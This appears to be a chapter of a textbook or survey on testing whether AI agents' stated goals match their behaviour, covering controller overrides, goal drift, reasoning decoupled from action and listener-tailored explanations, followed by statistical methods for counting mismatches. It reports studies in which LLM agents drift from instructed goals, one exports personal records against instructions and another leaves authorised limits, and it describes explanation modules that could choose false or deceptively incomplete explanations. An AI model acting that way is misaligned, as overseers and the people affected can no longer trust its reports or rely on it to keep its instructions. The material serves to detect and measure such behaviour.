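Many robots combine a part that plans ahead with a part that reacts immediately to events. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) calls these hybrid agents. Suppose the hospital robot is a hybrid agent. Its planner chooses deliveries and sends driving commands to a motion controller, which may replace a command to avoid a collision or save the battery. The explanation module reads only the planner's log.

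| Time | Planner's log | Motion controller | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Goal: sample to Ward 4. Command: turn left | Carries out the command | Turns left |
| 10:02 | Same goal. Command: straight on | Detects a crowd and substitutes a right turn | Turns right, towards Ward 2 |
| 10:04 | Same goal. Command: turn back | Detects a low battery and substitutes the route to the charger | Drives past Ward 2 |

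A nurse on Ward 2 asks at 10:04 why the robot is there, and the module returns "I am delivering an urgent sample to Ward 4". This answer reports the planner's goal correctly but gives the wrong reason for the robot passing Ward 2, because the battery rule produced the movement. The nurse may also conclude that the sample will arrive soon, although the robot is about to spend an hour at the charger.

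The fault is that the overrides are missing from the log, not that they happen. The robot should not drive into a crowd for the sake of consistency, and retraining the planner would achieve nothing. It would be worse if the controller reported "command completed" after each substitution, because the planner would then store a false position and base its next plan on it.

Sado and colleagues describe a family of agents that could detect the first override. In goal-driven autonomy, the planner outputs a list of actions and the states they are expected to lead to. Another component compares the expected states with the sensor readings, and when they differ it generates an explanation and, if necessary, a new goal. At 10:02 the robot was not as far along the main corridor as planned, so this component would detect a mismatch.

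An override is only one possible cause of a failed comparison. Sado and colleagues list others, including a flawed model of the surroundings, a mistaken perception and some hidden factor. To distinguish these from an override, engineers can record both the movement commands the planner issued and those that reached the wheels. If the two match and the robot still ends up in the wrong place, the cause is more likely to be the map or the sensors.

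Without that record, the timing of the mismatches is a useful clue. Overrides cluster around whatever triggers the controller, such as visiting hours or a low battery, and have little to do with which item is urgent. A tester with a simulator can keep the delivery goal fixed, drain the battery halfway along the route and check whether the explanation mentions the low battery. Winikoff proposes tagging each action with the component that chose it, which would give the module accurate information to report.

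### Behaviour drifts while the stated goal stays the same

A language-model agent usually receives its goal in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of its context (the text it works from). The context then fills up with messages, results and records of the agent's own actions. In goal drift, the agent gradually departs from its original goal during a run. Unlike goal misgeneralisation, goal drift requires no change to the model's training, and the agent may behave perfectly for the first hour.

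*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured goal drift with a simulated fund manager. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of its portfolio. Each quarter it received a budget, a list of stocks and tools for trading. Fast-growing stocks had high emissions and low-emission stocks grew slowly, so no purchase served both goals. The agent also received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no instruction to switch.

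Their main score, drift, is the share of the budget that the agent spends on suitable stocks without pressure minus the share it spends on them under pressure. An agent that spends 80% without pressure and 60% under it has a drift score of 0.2. Under a short system prompt, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent to ignore the other objective completely, reduced drift significantly in every case.

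Emphasis helped less when the agent had to switch goals. In a harder version, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion and then cut emissions instead. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when it had pursued profit for 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. The models were generally worse at selling their old high-emission stocks than at choosing new ones, so a monitor that checked only purchases would have missed much of the drift.

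Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the models drifted much less in nearly all cases, which suggests that distance from the prompt was not the main cause of the drift. When they filled the phase with nonsense replies from the agent, the models drifted more as the replies accumulated. This evidence is only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

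The stated goal stays fixed as behaviour drifts if the module copies it from the system prompt. But when Arike and colleagues asked the models at the end of each run what goal they were following, the answers largely changed with the behaviour. Usually, models that drifted more named a mixed goal or the wrong one more often, though in some of the longest runs GPT-4o drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku but reported a changed goal less often. Still, this kind of inconsistency seems most likely in a design that displays a stored goal, because the stored text can't change when the behaviour does.

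Newer models resist the original pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test and found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting typically identified the correct goal but struggled to pursue it. In runs that also included a change of goal, several models invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. This is the clearest case in these experiments of behaviour that does not match a correctly stated goal.

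Ambiguity in the prompt may explain part of the effect, since GPT-5 mini followed the goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks already held. Most models recovered well in a second setting, ordering a hospital's emergency queue, so a result from one environment does not reliably predict the result in another.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, had coding agents complete 12 programming tasks under a written rule, with arguments against the rule in the code comments. One rule required the agent to reuse a cached login for speed instead of checking it again. Over ten runs, GPT-5 mini's violations of that rule rose from none at the start to 100% by the ninth task. It hardly drifted when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, so drift depended on the direction of the pressure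 as well as the length of the run. Drift was sometimes visible to users, as when Grok Code Fast 1 reported that it had exported personal records without anonymising them, against its instructions.

An agent can also lose part of its goal. Long-running agents often summarise their context to save space, and *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that this can silently erase rules given earlier in the run. An explanation module that reads the original file would then cite a rule that is no longer in the policy's context. Rules are safer in system messages that the software preserves unchanged.

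To detect drift, a tester can give the agent the same choice early and late in a run and compare the answers. If they differ, the tester can clear the context while keeping the prompt and the state of the world the same. When Arike and colleagues did this, drift no longer rose with the length of the earlier phase, which suggests that the accumulated context caused it, rather than the complexity of the portfolio. The tester can also repeat the run to check whether the drift was due to chance. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents stay within authorised limits over many steps. For the three models that drifted most, a task that went wrong at least once went wrong in about 83–86% of its runs, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

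Some changes in an agent's behaviour are legitimate. A robot that starts carrying only insulin after a call from the pharmacy has changed its priorities, but an observer who missed the call would record goal drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes distinguishing acceptable adaptation from goal drift as an open problem. For a narrow agent, it probably helps to specify in advance who may change the goal and how.

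### The action does not use the stated reasoning

A driving model that writes its reasons before it plans a trajectory might have learned to describe a scene as an expert would and, separately, to continue the car's current motion. If it does both well on ordinary roads, the text and trajectory will usually agree there, even though neither depends on the other.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, looked for this by training versions of the same model with different information removed. They built about 50,000 examples from recorded human driving. Each contained camera images, the car's speed, recent positions and route as text, a written chain of reasoning, and the human driver's trajectory. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning after being given the driver's trajectory and told to explain it, so the reasoning that the models learned to imitate was itself a post hoc explanation.

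The plans were scored up to three seconds ahead, both by comparing them with the human's driving (open-loop) and by carrying them out in a simulator (closed-loop).

| What the model had in training and use | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images, motion and route | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
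| Images and written reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasoning, alone or together with the camera input, made almost no difference to performance. Removing the motion and route data made performance much worse. A second base model gave similar results, as did OmniDrive, a driving system whose training splits the reasoning into several sub-tasks and uses counterfactual reasoning intended to reduce reliance on data such as the car's own motion. Song and colleagues concluded that the models plan by extrapolating from the car's recent motion. Their "Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis" is that current training produces reasoning as a by-product, with little or no causal role in the plan.

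They also tried reinforcement learning, which lowered the scores slightly. This is not very surprising, because the training rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and correctly formatted output, but did not reward trajectories for following the text.

Manalu and colleagues object that such ablations compare models with different training, so they can't show whether a particular model uses its own text. The objection is correct for the scores above, but Song and colleagues also tested finished models. In one test, they replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible decision from another scene and let the model continue. The scores hardly changed (92.39 and 92.17). In another, they mirrored the car's recorded path from left to right without changing the images. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction, but in every output they inspected, the text still gave reasons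 for the original manoeuvre.

These results strongly suggest that the reasoning contributed little in these particular models. They don't show whether it could contribute more without the motion-data shortcut, because no version lacked both the motion data and the reasoning. The benchmark may also be too easy to reveal this, since a model that can score 92 without cameras would gain little by learning to use its text.

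In normal driving, there may be no outward sign that a model's stated decision is decoupled from its trajectory. The decoupling becomes visible when the processes that produce them give different results, for example when a car that has been drifting left has good reason to go right. Researchers can test for it by changing the stated decision while holding everything else fixed, or by changing the motion data, and then checking whether the text and the trajectory still agree.

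### The explanation suits its listener

The remaining cause is how the module selects its statements. Tathagata Chakraborti and Subbarao Kambhampati analysed this in two 2019 papers, *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* and *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*. They start from model reconciliation, a method for explaining a plan that puzzles someone. The planner has its own model of the task and an estimate of the listener's model. It searches for changes to the listener's model that would make the plan look best, then outputs those changes as its explanation.

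Suppose the robot takes the long way to Ward 4. The nurse believes the short corridor is open, but cleaners have closed it until noon. The robot also knows that one of the lifts is slow today, which doesn't affect this trip. Telling the nurse that the short corridor is closed is enough to make the route look sensible, so the module can leave out the lift and the cleaning schedule.

The search does not require the changes to be true. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that the same procedure can produce "alternative explanations", which are false but have the other properties of a good explanation. For example, the false statement "There is an emergency in the short corridor" would also make the long route look best, and it might end the conversation sooner. This can happen even if the designers made no mistake about the robot's goals, as long as they let the module choose from statements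 that its own model contradicts.

There is still a good case for allowing simplified explanations. As Wick saw, the real reasoning can be too complicated for the person asking, and a nurse with a full ward wants one sentence. Chakraborti and Kambhampati go further and ask whether an outright falsehood could sometimes be acceptable for the greater good, comparing this to doctors and patients. The case for falsehoods seems much weaker for a delivery robot. The nurse has not agreed to be lied to, and a false emergency could send staff running to an empty corridor.

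Distinguishing between error, simplification and deception is useful because people tend to allege deception too early. An error is a false statement that the module had no way to detect as false. The copied line about urgency is an error if nobody updated it after retraining. Other examples are a goal guessed from Q-values that fit two outcomes, and a description limited to a vocabulary that has no word for what the policy responds to.

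A simplification leaves out or approximates part of the truth without changing what the listener should do, so whether a statement counts as one depends on the listener. "The short corridor is closed" is a fair simplification for the nurse, who only wants the sample, but it could mislead a porter who is planning the afternoon's rounds and needs to know that the corridor reopens at noon.

A false explanation is deceptive only if the module had the accurate information and chose the misleading version because of what the listener would come to believe. Engineers can check both conditions in a planner like the one above by comparing the explanation with the planner's own model and reading the rule that ranked the candidate explanations. They can also change the module's estimate of what the nurse believes and run it again. An honest module may then mention different facts, so a change of wording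 proves little. A switch to a claim that the planner's model contradicts is much stronger evidence of deception, especially if a true explanation of similar length was available.

A true statement can also be deceptive. "I am on my way to Ward 4" could be literally true of a robot that will charge for an hour first. If the module had the charging time and left it out because nurses complain about delays, the omission is deceptive by the same standard.

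Evidence of deception is harder to get for a language model, which has no separate list of candidate statements to inspect. Training on human approval might teach it to give polished descriptions of itself without its ever rejecting an accurate one. "Misleading" is the safer word until someone has shown that the model had an accurate account and gave a different one because of its expected effect on the listener. Sometimes people are responsible for the deception. A manufacturer that knows the line about urgency is false and ships it anyway has deceived the hospital, however simple the module is.

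Several of these causes can operate in one robot, so each test in the table changes something that the others hold fixed.

| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The policy learned a different goal | Competent pursuit of something else in unfamiliar layouts | Move the stated target away from whatever usually accompanies it |
| A controller overrides the logged goal | Mismatches cluster around crowds, low battery or other triggers | Compare issued with executed commands; trigger the controller with the goal held fixed |
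| Behaviour drifts over a long run | Early choices fit the goal and later ones do not, including failures to undo old actions | Repeat the same choice early and late; clear the context but keep the prompt and the state of the world |
| The action does not use the stated reasoning | Text and action part when recent motion and the scene call for different actions | Replace the stated decision, or alter the motion data, with all else unchanged |
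| The explanation suits its listener | Accounts of one action contradict each other or the agent's own records | Vary the assumed listener and check every claim against the log |

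## Turning explanations into checkable claims and counting mismatches

Testing a stated goal means comparing what an agent stated with what it did, which requires a rule for what counts as a mismatch. The method used can greatly change the result. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) reports that a poker-playing language model contradicted its stated decision 26.4% of the time when software extracted the decision from the model's prose, and 0.7% when the model wrote it on a labelled line.

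The tester first obtains a statement from the agent and records when the agent made it. The tester then reduces the statement to a claim that could turn out false, labels each action as matching the claim or not, and counts the mismatches.

### From a sentence to a condition

The statement should come before the action. If a tester asks the hospital robot about a trip it has already finished, the explanation module can fit its answer to the trip. Language models have a further problem, which *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) calls deferred commitment. Someone asks a model to pick a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret, and later asks what it was. The model answers "7", but the second question changed the text it was working from, so the answer does not show that it had settled on 7 beforehand. For the same reason, a goal stated after a trip is weak evidence of what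 the agent was aiming at when it set off. Logging the time of each statement and what the agent had observed by then helps testers avoid counting a legitimate change of plan as a mismatch.

"I deliver urgent items first" is too loose to check. Tagged items may not be truly urgent, "first" could refer to collection or delivery, and the sentence does not cover a broken lift. One testable version is that whenever the robot is free and can reach at least one tagged and one untagged item that are waiting, it next collects a tagged item. The conditions about the robot and the waiting items determine when the claim applies, and only the part about what it collects next can be false. Each decision therefore gets one of three labels: match, mismatch or not applicable.

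| Time | Waiting | Robot collects | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | Tagged sample, letter | Sample | Match |
| 09:20 | Letter, linen | Letter | Does not apply |
| 09:40 | Tagged medicine, letter | Letter | Mismatch |
| 09:55 | Tagged sample (lift broken), letter | Letter | Does not apply |

The clause about reachable items, like the definition of "urgent", must be set before the robot moves. Otherwise, it could be an excuse added after the 09:55 trip.

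The form of the condition depends on the kind of goal. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) distinguishes achievement goals, where something should become true eventually, from maintenance goals, where something should always be true. "I am taking this sample to Ward 4" states an achievement goal. Stopping to charge on the way does not contradict it, and no log could prove it false, because the robot might still arrive later. Adding a deadline, such as 20 minutes, makes the claim testable.

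"I keep my battery above 20%" states a maintenance goal, and a single reading of 19% makes it false. That may be stricter than the designers intended. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) describes a robot that refuels once its fuel drops below a threshold, which is a reactive maintenance goal. With a proactive goal, the robot would act early enough to avoid the drop. A hospital robot that reaches 19% and then drives to the charger satisfies the reactive goal but not the proactive one, so the tester has to know which goal the module's sentence describes.

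The explanation "I deliver urgent items first" works like a maintenance goal that applies at every choice, so one wrong trip refutes it if it is taken literally. Testers usually want to know how often it fails, so they count mismatches. They could also use formal treatments of desires, which score whole stretches of behaviour.

### Reading a decision from prose or from a tag

Wang had language models play Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which a player can fold (give up the hand), check (pass), call (match a bet) or raise. The four players at a table were the same model with different prompts. With one prompt, the model had to reason step by step, write a line beginning "DECISION" that named one of the four actions, and then output the action in a format the game could carry out. The mismatch rate is the share of decisions in which the action on the "DECISION" line differs from the one the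 game received.

Wang extracted the stated action with two parsers. One searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and kept the last match. The other read the decision line, or tag.

| Model | Mismatches, from prose (95% interval) | Readable | Mismatches, from tag (95% interval) | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% (20.7–33.1) | 51% | 0.7% (0.4–1.2) | 95% |
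| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% (18.0–26.6) | 76% | 1.8% (0.9–3.5) | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few to measure | 0.7% | 1.4% (0.9–2.2) | 62% |

The prose parser made errors because a player who reasons well mentions several actions before choosing one. If the model writes "I should raise, though against a bigger bet it would be best to call" and then raises, the parser records a call and the software counts a mismatch, even though the model did what it said it should.

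The widths of the intervals suggest that Haiku's two rates come from different runs, with roughly 200 readable decisions behind the first and 2,000 behind the second. Flash-Lite's two rates seem to come from the same run, so its fall from 22.0% to 1.8% is the cleaner comparison. DeepSeek's 1.4% leaves out the 38% of responses that ended before the model wrote a tag. The overall rate would be about 0.9% if none of those responses contained a mismatch and about 39% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the width of the range is a reason to report the 1.4% together with the 62% of responses it covers.

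Pattern-matching parsers often fail to read answers, and how often they fail varies by model and task. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), parsing failed on 5% of one small Llama 3 model's answers on an easy science test and 47% on a harder general one. Two agents can therefore appear to differ in consistency only because one words its answers in a way the parser can read.

If the agent's makers will not add a tag, a second language model can extract the claim. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) describes extractors that output values in a fixed format and, where possible, choose from a closed list. People who checked a sample agreed closely on whether the extractions were right, but the extractors still made occasional errors that could bias the results. *LogicSkills* (2026) reports an audit of 100 extractions that found one clear failure, in which the extractor missed that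 the model had changed its answer partway through. Such changes are also the most important ones for a test of goals to detect, so an audit should probably include plenty of them.

### Conclusions that do not follow from the reasoning

A tag covers only the step from decision to action, and an agent can carry out a poorly reasoned decision perfectly. To examine the reasoning before the decision, Wang had Haiku write four labelled lines on each turn: its equity (its estimated chance of winning), the pot odds, a rule, and its decision. Pot odds are the amount needed to stay in, divided by the pot after that amount is added. Paying 10 chips to stay in a pot of 50, for example, gives 10/(50 + 10), or about 0.167. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

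Wang also estimated each hand's true equity from 500 simulations and applied nearly the same rule to that estimate to get a reference decision. Haiku's decision matched it in 62.1% of 1,928 usable responses. Wang could sort 653 of Haiku's 731 errors by cause, and also sorted 466 errors made by DeepSeek-Reasoner.

| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity was more than 0.15 off | 37.8% | 51.5% |
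| Decision did not follow from the stated numbers and rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case, close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

The middle row shows the inconsistency. In one case, Haiku stated an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. The rule required a raise, because 0.42 is above the 0.217 threshold, but Haiku called and cited the hand's "marginal strength". A check that only compared the decision with the action would have passed this response.

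In 99.5% of the 218 errors of this kind, Haiku was too cautious, calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. Wang argues that a model that was simply bad at comparing numbers would err in both directions, and concludes that hedging language overrode the rule. The size of the errors supports this, since the stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average.

The 99.5% is less striking than it looks because it depends on how often the rule required a raise. When nobody has bet, staying in costs nothing, so the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05. Competent players would often check instead. If the rule required a raise on most turns, most violations would be cautious, whatever their cause. The rule was also not really Haiku's own, since the prompt supplied its wording. The same is true of the hospital robot's line about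 urgency, which was copied from a specification.

Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand. The share of all decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Of the remaining errors, 96.4% were still cautious. The improvement shows that Haiku could follow the rule more often than it had. But Wang also told Haiku that it "MUST raise" above the threshold, even with a weak-looking hand, so the instruction may have worked partly by encouraging raises. Testing a version that stressed folding as strongly would help separate the two explanations.

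### When the tag makes agreement easy

Wang's low mismatch rates show that these models rarely make errors in carrying a decision from one line to the next. This result is useful, but much weaker than showing that a stated goal governs an agent's behaviour.

A tag at the end of an agent's reasoning may mostly report a choice the agent has already made. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b collect a key and open a door in a small grid world. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move, to see which move it preferred at that point. In the median decision, the preference stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 99.87% of the 753 decisions where the text also announced a choice, the preference had settled before the announcement, with a median lead of 523 tokens. The study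 tested only one model in a simple world, and a forced choice may not show exactly what the model would have done.

The tag could also influence the action. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed a "Yes" or "No" in a model's own previous turn and measured how this changed its answer to a different question about the same thing. For example, the first question might be whether chess is a sport, and the second whether it is physically demanding. The earlier answer shifted the later one in all 22 models tested, though not always in the same direction. If a written decision affects the next output in a similar way, a statement and an action can agree partly because the tester asked for the statement.

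Asking may also change behaviour more broadly. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) describes agents that write out a psychological state before choosing in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without that step, the agents chose the action of interest, such as cooperating, more often in all five groups of conditions, though the rate stayed near zero in one group. Wang accepts that the four labelled lines may have altered Haiku's play.

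The simplest safeguard is to run the same decisions without asking for a statement and compare the actions. If the hospital robot collects tagged items on 88% of silent trips and 97% of trips with a tag, 88% is the better estimate of its behaviour in use, because the hospital will run it without tags.

The tester can also ask for a statement earlier. One that the robot makes at the depot, before it knows which corridors are busy, is easier to contradict than one it makes at the fork. It also helps to collect the plan and the action separately. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had models write a short plan and a bid under separate tags in simulated auctions where bidding an item's true value is always best. Laying out the possible outcomes roughly halved the bidding errors, but signs of understanding in the plans did not improve to match. A prompt to consider the worst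 case changed the plans but had no detectable effect on the bids, so measuring only the plans would have favoured the less effective prompt.

### Choosing the denominator

The robot's log has one mismatch in four trips, but the claim applied to only two of them. The mismatch rate is therefore 25% of all trips and 50% of the trips to which the claim applied. The 50% figure is the better test of the goal, because the robot had no chance to act against the goal on the other two trips. The 25% figure may be more useful to a ward manager who wants to know how often the problem will occur.

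In Wang's study, Haiku's 218 rule-breaking decisions are 33.4% of its sorted errors and 11.3% of its usable responses. Comparing the first percentage with another agent's rate over all decisions would make Haiku's rate look about three times as high as it is.

Mismatches can also be much less common when an agent succeeds. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) reports on agents that explore a text game by planning several moves ahead through rooms they have not yet seen. A move led to a different room from the one named in the plan in 809 of 3,953 planning rounds (20%), but in only 4 of 1,141 successful rounds (0.4%). A tester who counted only successful rounds would have missed nearly all the mismatches.

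The share of runs with at least one contradiction also grows with the length of the run. An agent that contradicts itself on 2% of decisions, independently each time, will do so at least once in about 64% of runs of 50 decisions.

Even a rate with a sensible denominator needs an interval. A common choice is the Wilson interval, which *CogniLoad* (2025) gives as

(p + z²/2n ± z √[(p(1 − p) + z²/4n) / n]) / (1 + z²/n)

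In the Wilson interval, p is the observed mismatch rate, n is the number of decisions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 60 mismatches in 500 decisions, p is 12% and the interval runs from about 9.4% to 15.1%. The simpler normal approximation works well enough for this sample but fails when mismatches are rare. With no mismatches in 20 decisions, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval goes up to 16%.

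### Correcting for the judge's errors

A program can label the robot's trips from the log, but it can't easily check a claim such as "I take extra care around patients". Testers therefore often use a judge model, a language model that labels whether a statement and an action agree. The judge makes errors. Its sensitivity is the share of real mismatches it flags, and its specificity is the share of real matches it passes.

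Suppose the 60 mismatches above are flags from a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for this kind of problem. The flagged rate is made up of real mismatches that the judge caught and real matches that it flagged by mistake:

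flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.85 ≈ 8.2%

The expected counts show where the difference comes from.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real mismatch | 37 | 4 | 41 |
| Real match | 23 | 436 | 459 |
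| Total | 60 | 440 | 500 |

More than a third of the flags are false alarms, even though the judge classifies 95% of the matches correctly, because matches far outnumber mismatches. A perfectly consistent robot would still have a flagged rate of 5% with this judge. The raw flagged rate overstates the true mismatch rate whenever the true rate is below a third, as it usually is for agents that mostly do what they say.

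The 8.2% estimate also needs an interval, which is wider than the Wilson interval because people had to estimate the judge's accuracy from a limited number of labels. If they labelled 100 mismatches and 100 matches, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval from about 1% to 13.5%. Labelling another 300 matches would narrow it to roughly 4% to 12.6%, but labelling another 300 mismatches would hardly change it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's false-alarm rate.

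The correction can't make up for a poor judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect and, in one case, flagged nothing. When such a judge's flagged rate is near zero, the tester still knows almost nothing about the true rate. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.2 and no false alarms, a flagged rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%. The tester also has to measure sensitivity on the same unit as the rate, so they can't use the share of defect types a judge catches to correct a rate per conversational turn.

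Comparing two agents, or one agent before and after a repair, is riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used judge models to compare how accurately two language models answered biology questions. The better model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw labels from one judge put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put it 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at assessing that model's answers. A method based on separate human labels for each model got the direction right but overestimated the lead. A repair that changes how the hospital robot words its explanations could also change how accurately the judge assesses them, so the tester should label new examples after the repair.

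People have to supply the labels, and how well they agree with the judge varies widely. Researchers often report this agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *RFEval* (2026), a judge's kappa with people was 0.92 for identifying which answer a piece of reasoning supported and 0.70 for recognising whether the reasoning pointed out a planted flaw. People agreed with each other about as well on both tasks. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reports 0.64 to 0.82 for three measures of how well agents' goals, plans and actions fit together. But *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which compared a judge with one person on 56 steps, found values as low as 0.11 for labels of what an agent was doing at each step.

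A judge can agree with people on a high percentage of decisions and still be useless. If people label 8% of decisions as mismatches, a judge that never flags anything agrees with them 92% of the time, but its kappa and sensitivity are both 0.

### Chance, repeated runs and shared conditions

Some statements match the agent's actions by chance. Suppose the hospital robot names its next item before each trip and chooses between one tagged and one untagged item. It names the tagged item on 90% of trips and collects the tagged item on 90%. If its statements and choices were independent, they would differ on 18% of trips (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). A measured mismatch rate of 12% would therefore be only six percentage points better than chance. The tester can estimate the chance rate by pairing each statement with an action from a different, randomly chosen trip.

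Randomness in the agent can also produce mismatches. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four language-model agents ten times on each of 200 questions and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per question. Evaluations based on single runs ranked the models wrongly 29.3% of the time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that repeated runs of tool-using agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, but produced identical final texts less than 5% of the time. A tester should therefore compare logged actions and reduced claims, and treat differences in wording as normal.

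Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, separate systematic disagreement from this kind of noise. In their systems, one model plans and another acts, and both report the state of a puzzle in fixed fields that a program compares. On 300 fixed observations, they sampled each role repeatedly to measure how often it disagreed with itself, then subtracted the average of the two rates from the rate of disagreement between the roles. With Claude Opus 5 in both roles, 22.8 percentage points of disagreement remained. Even among runs in which the actor followed the planner's sub-goals perfectly, 82.9% contained at least one disagreement about the state.

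Decisions made under shared conditions are not independent evidence. If a lift breaks on Tuesday morning, it may affect every trip until noon, and the tester learns little more from 20 mismatches that morning than from one. Wang raises the same problem for poker, where decisions in one hand share the same cards, and for that reason treats a borderline result about Haiku's prompts as only suggestive.

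A rough adjustment is to divide the number of decisions by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of decisions per group and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike decisions in a group are. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to groups of eight interacting copies of an agent. If the robot's 500 decisions come from 25 shifts of 20 trips and the ICC is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the 500 decisions are equivalent to about 172 independent ones. The interval around the raw 12% then widens from 9.4–15.1% to about 8.0–17.7%.

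Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for standard errors that allow for such groups, and on one reading test they were three times as large as the ordinary ones. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) instead resamples whole groups, in its case agents' complete runs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines this with the correction for judge error by resampling whole papers and redrawing the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time. For the robot, this would mean resampling shifts. None of these methods works well with only three or four shifts, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals based on the normal approximation are unreliable for small samples, grouped or not. A tester's time is usually better spent on more shifts than on more trips per shift.

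### What to report

Fiedler recommends that evaluations with judge models state what they are estimating, how they calibrated the judge and what their intervals cover, and that they weaken their claims when the judge is poor. For a mismatch rate between stated goals and behaviour, a report should state:

- the wording of the statement, how the tester obtained it, and how long before the action the agent made it;
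- the condition used to test the statement, when the tester fixed it, and the cases to which it does not apply;
- how the tester extracted claims and actions, and what share of responses were unreadable;
- the number of mismatches, the number of decisions to which the claim applied, and the total number of decisions, including those from failed runs;
- the raw and corrected rates, with the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the number of human labels behind them, and whether those labels cover the agent under test;
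- how well the human labellers agreed with one another;
- the mismatch rate expected from chance, and how often the agent disagrees with itself on identical inputs;
- the number of independent runs or shifts, and whether the interval allows for decisions that share conditions;
- whether the agent acted differently when nobody asked it for a statement.

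## Testing a stated goal against recorded behaviour

A mismatch rate counts every departure from the stated goal equally, even though a robot that skips an urgent item because it is a minute farther away has departed less than one that crosses the whole building to avoid it. If a tester can estimate how long each option would have taken, they can use a log of ordinary trips to check how well the stated goal explains the robot's choices, and whether another goal explains them better, without access to the policy.

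### Working backwards from actions to goals

A planner starts from a goal and finds actions that achieve it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and works out how probable they would be under each candidate goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, developed it as a model of how people infer goals from movement. It assumes that an agent usually, but not always, picks a good action for its goal:

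P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(βQ)

Q measures how well the action serves the goal from that state, for example as the negative of the number of minutes the agent would then need to reach the goal. To turn the right-hand side into probabilities, the tester divides it by its sum over all available actions. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent chooses actions with higher Q. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action.

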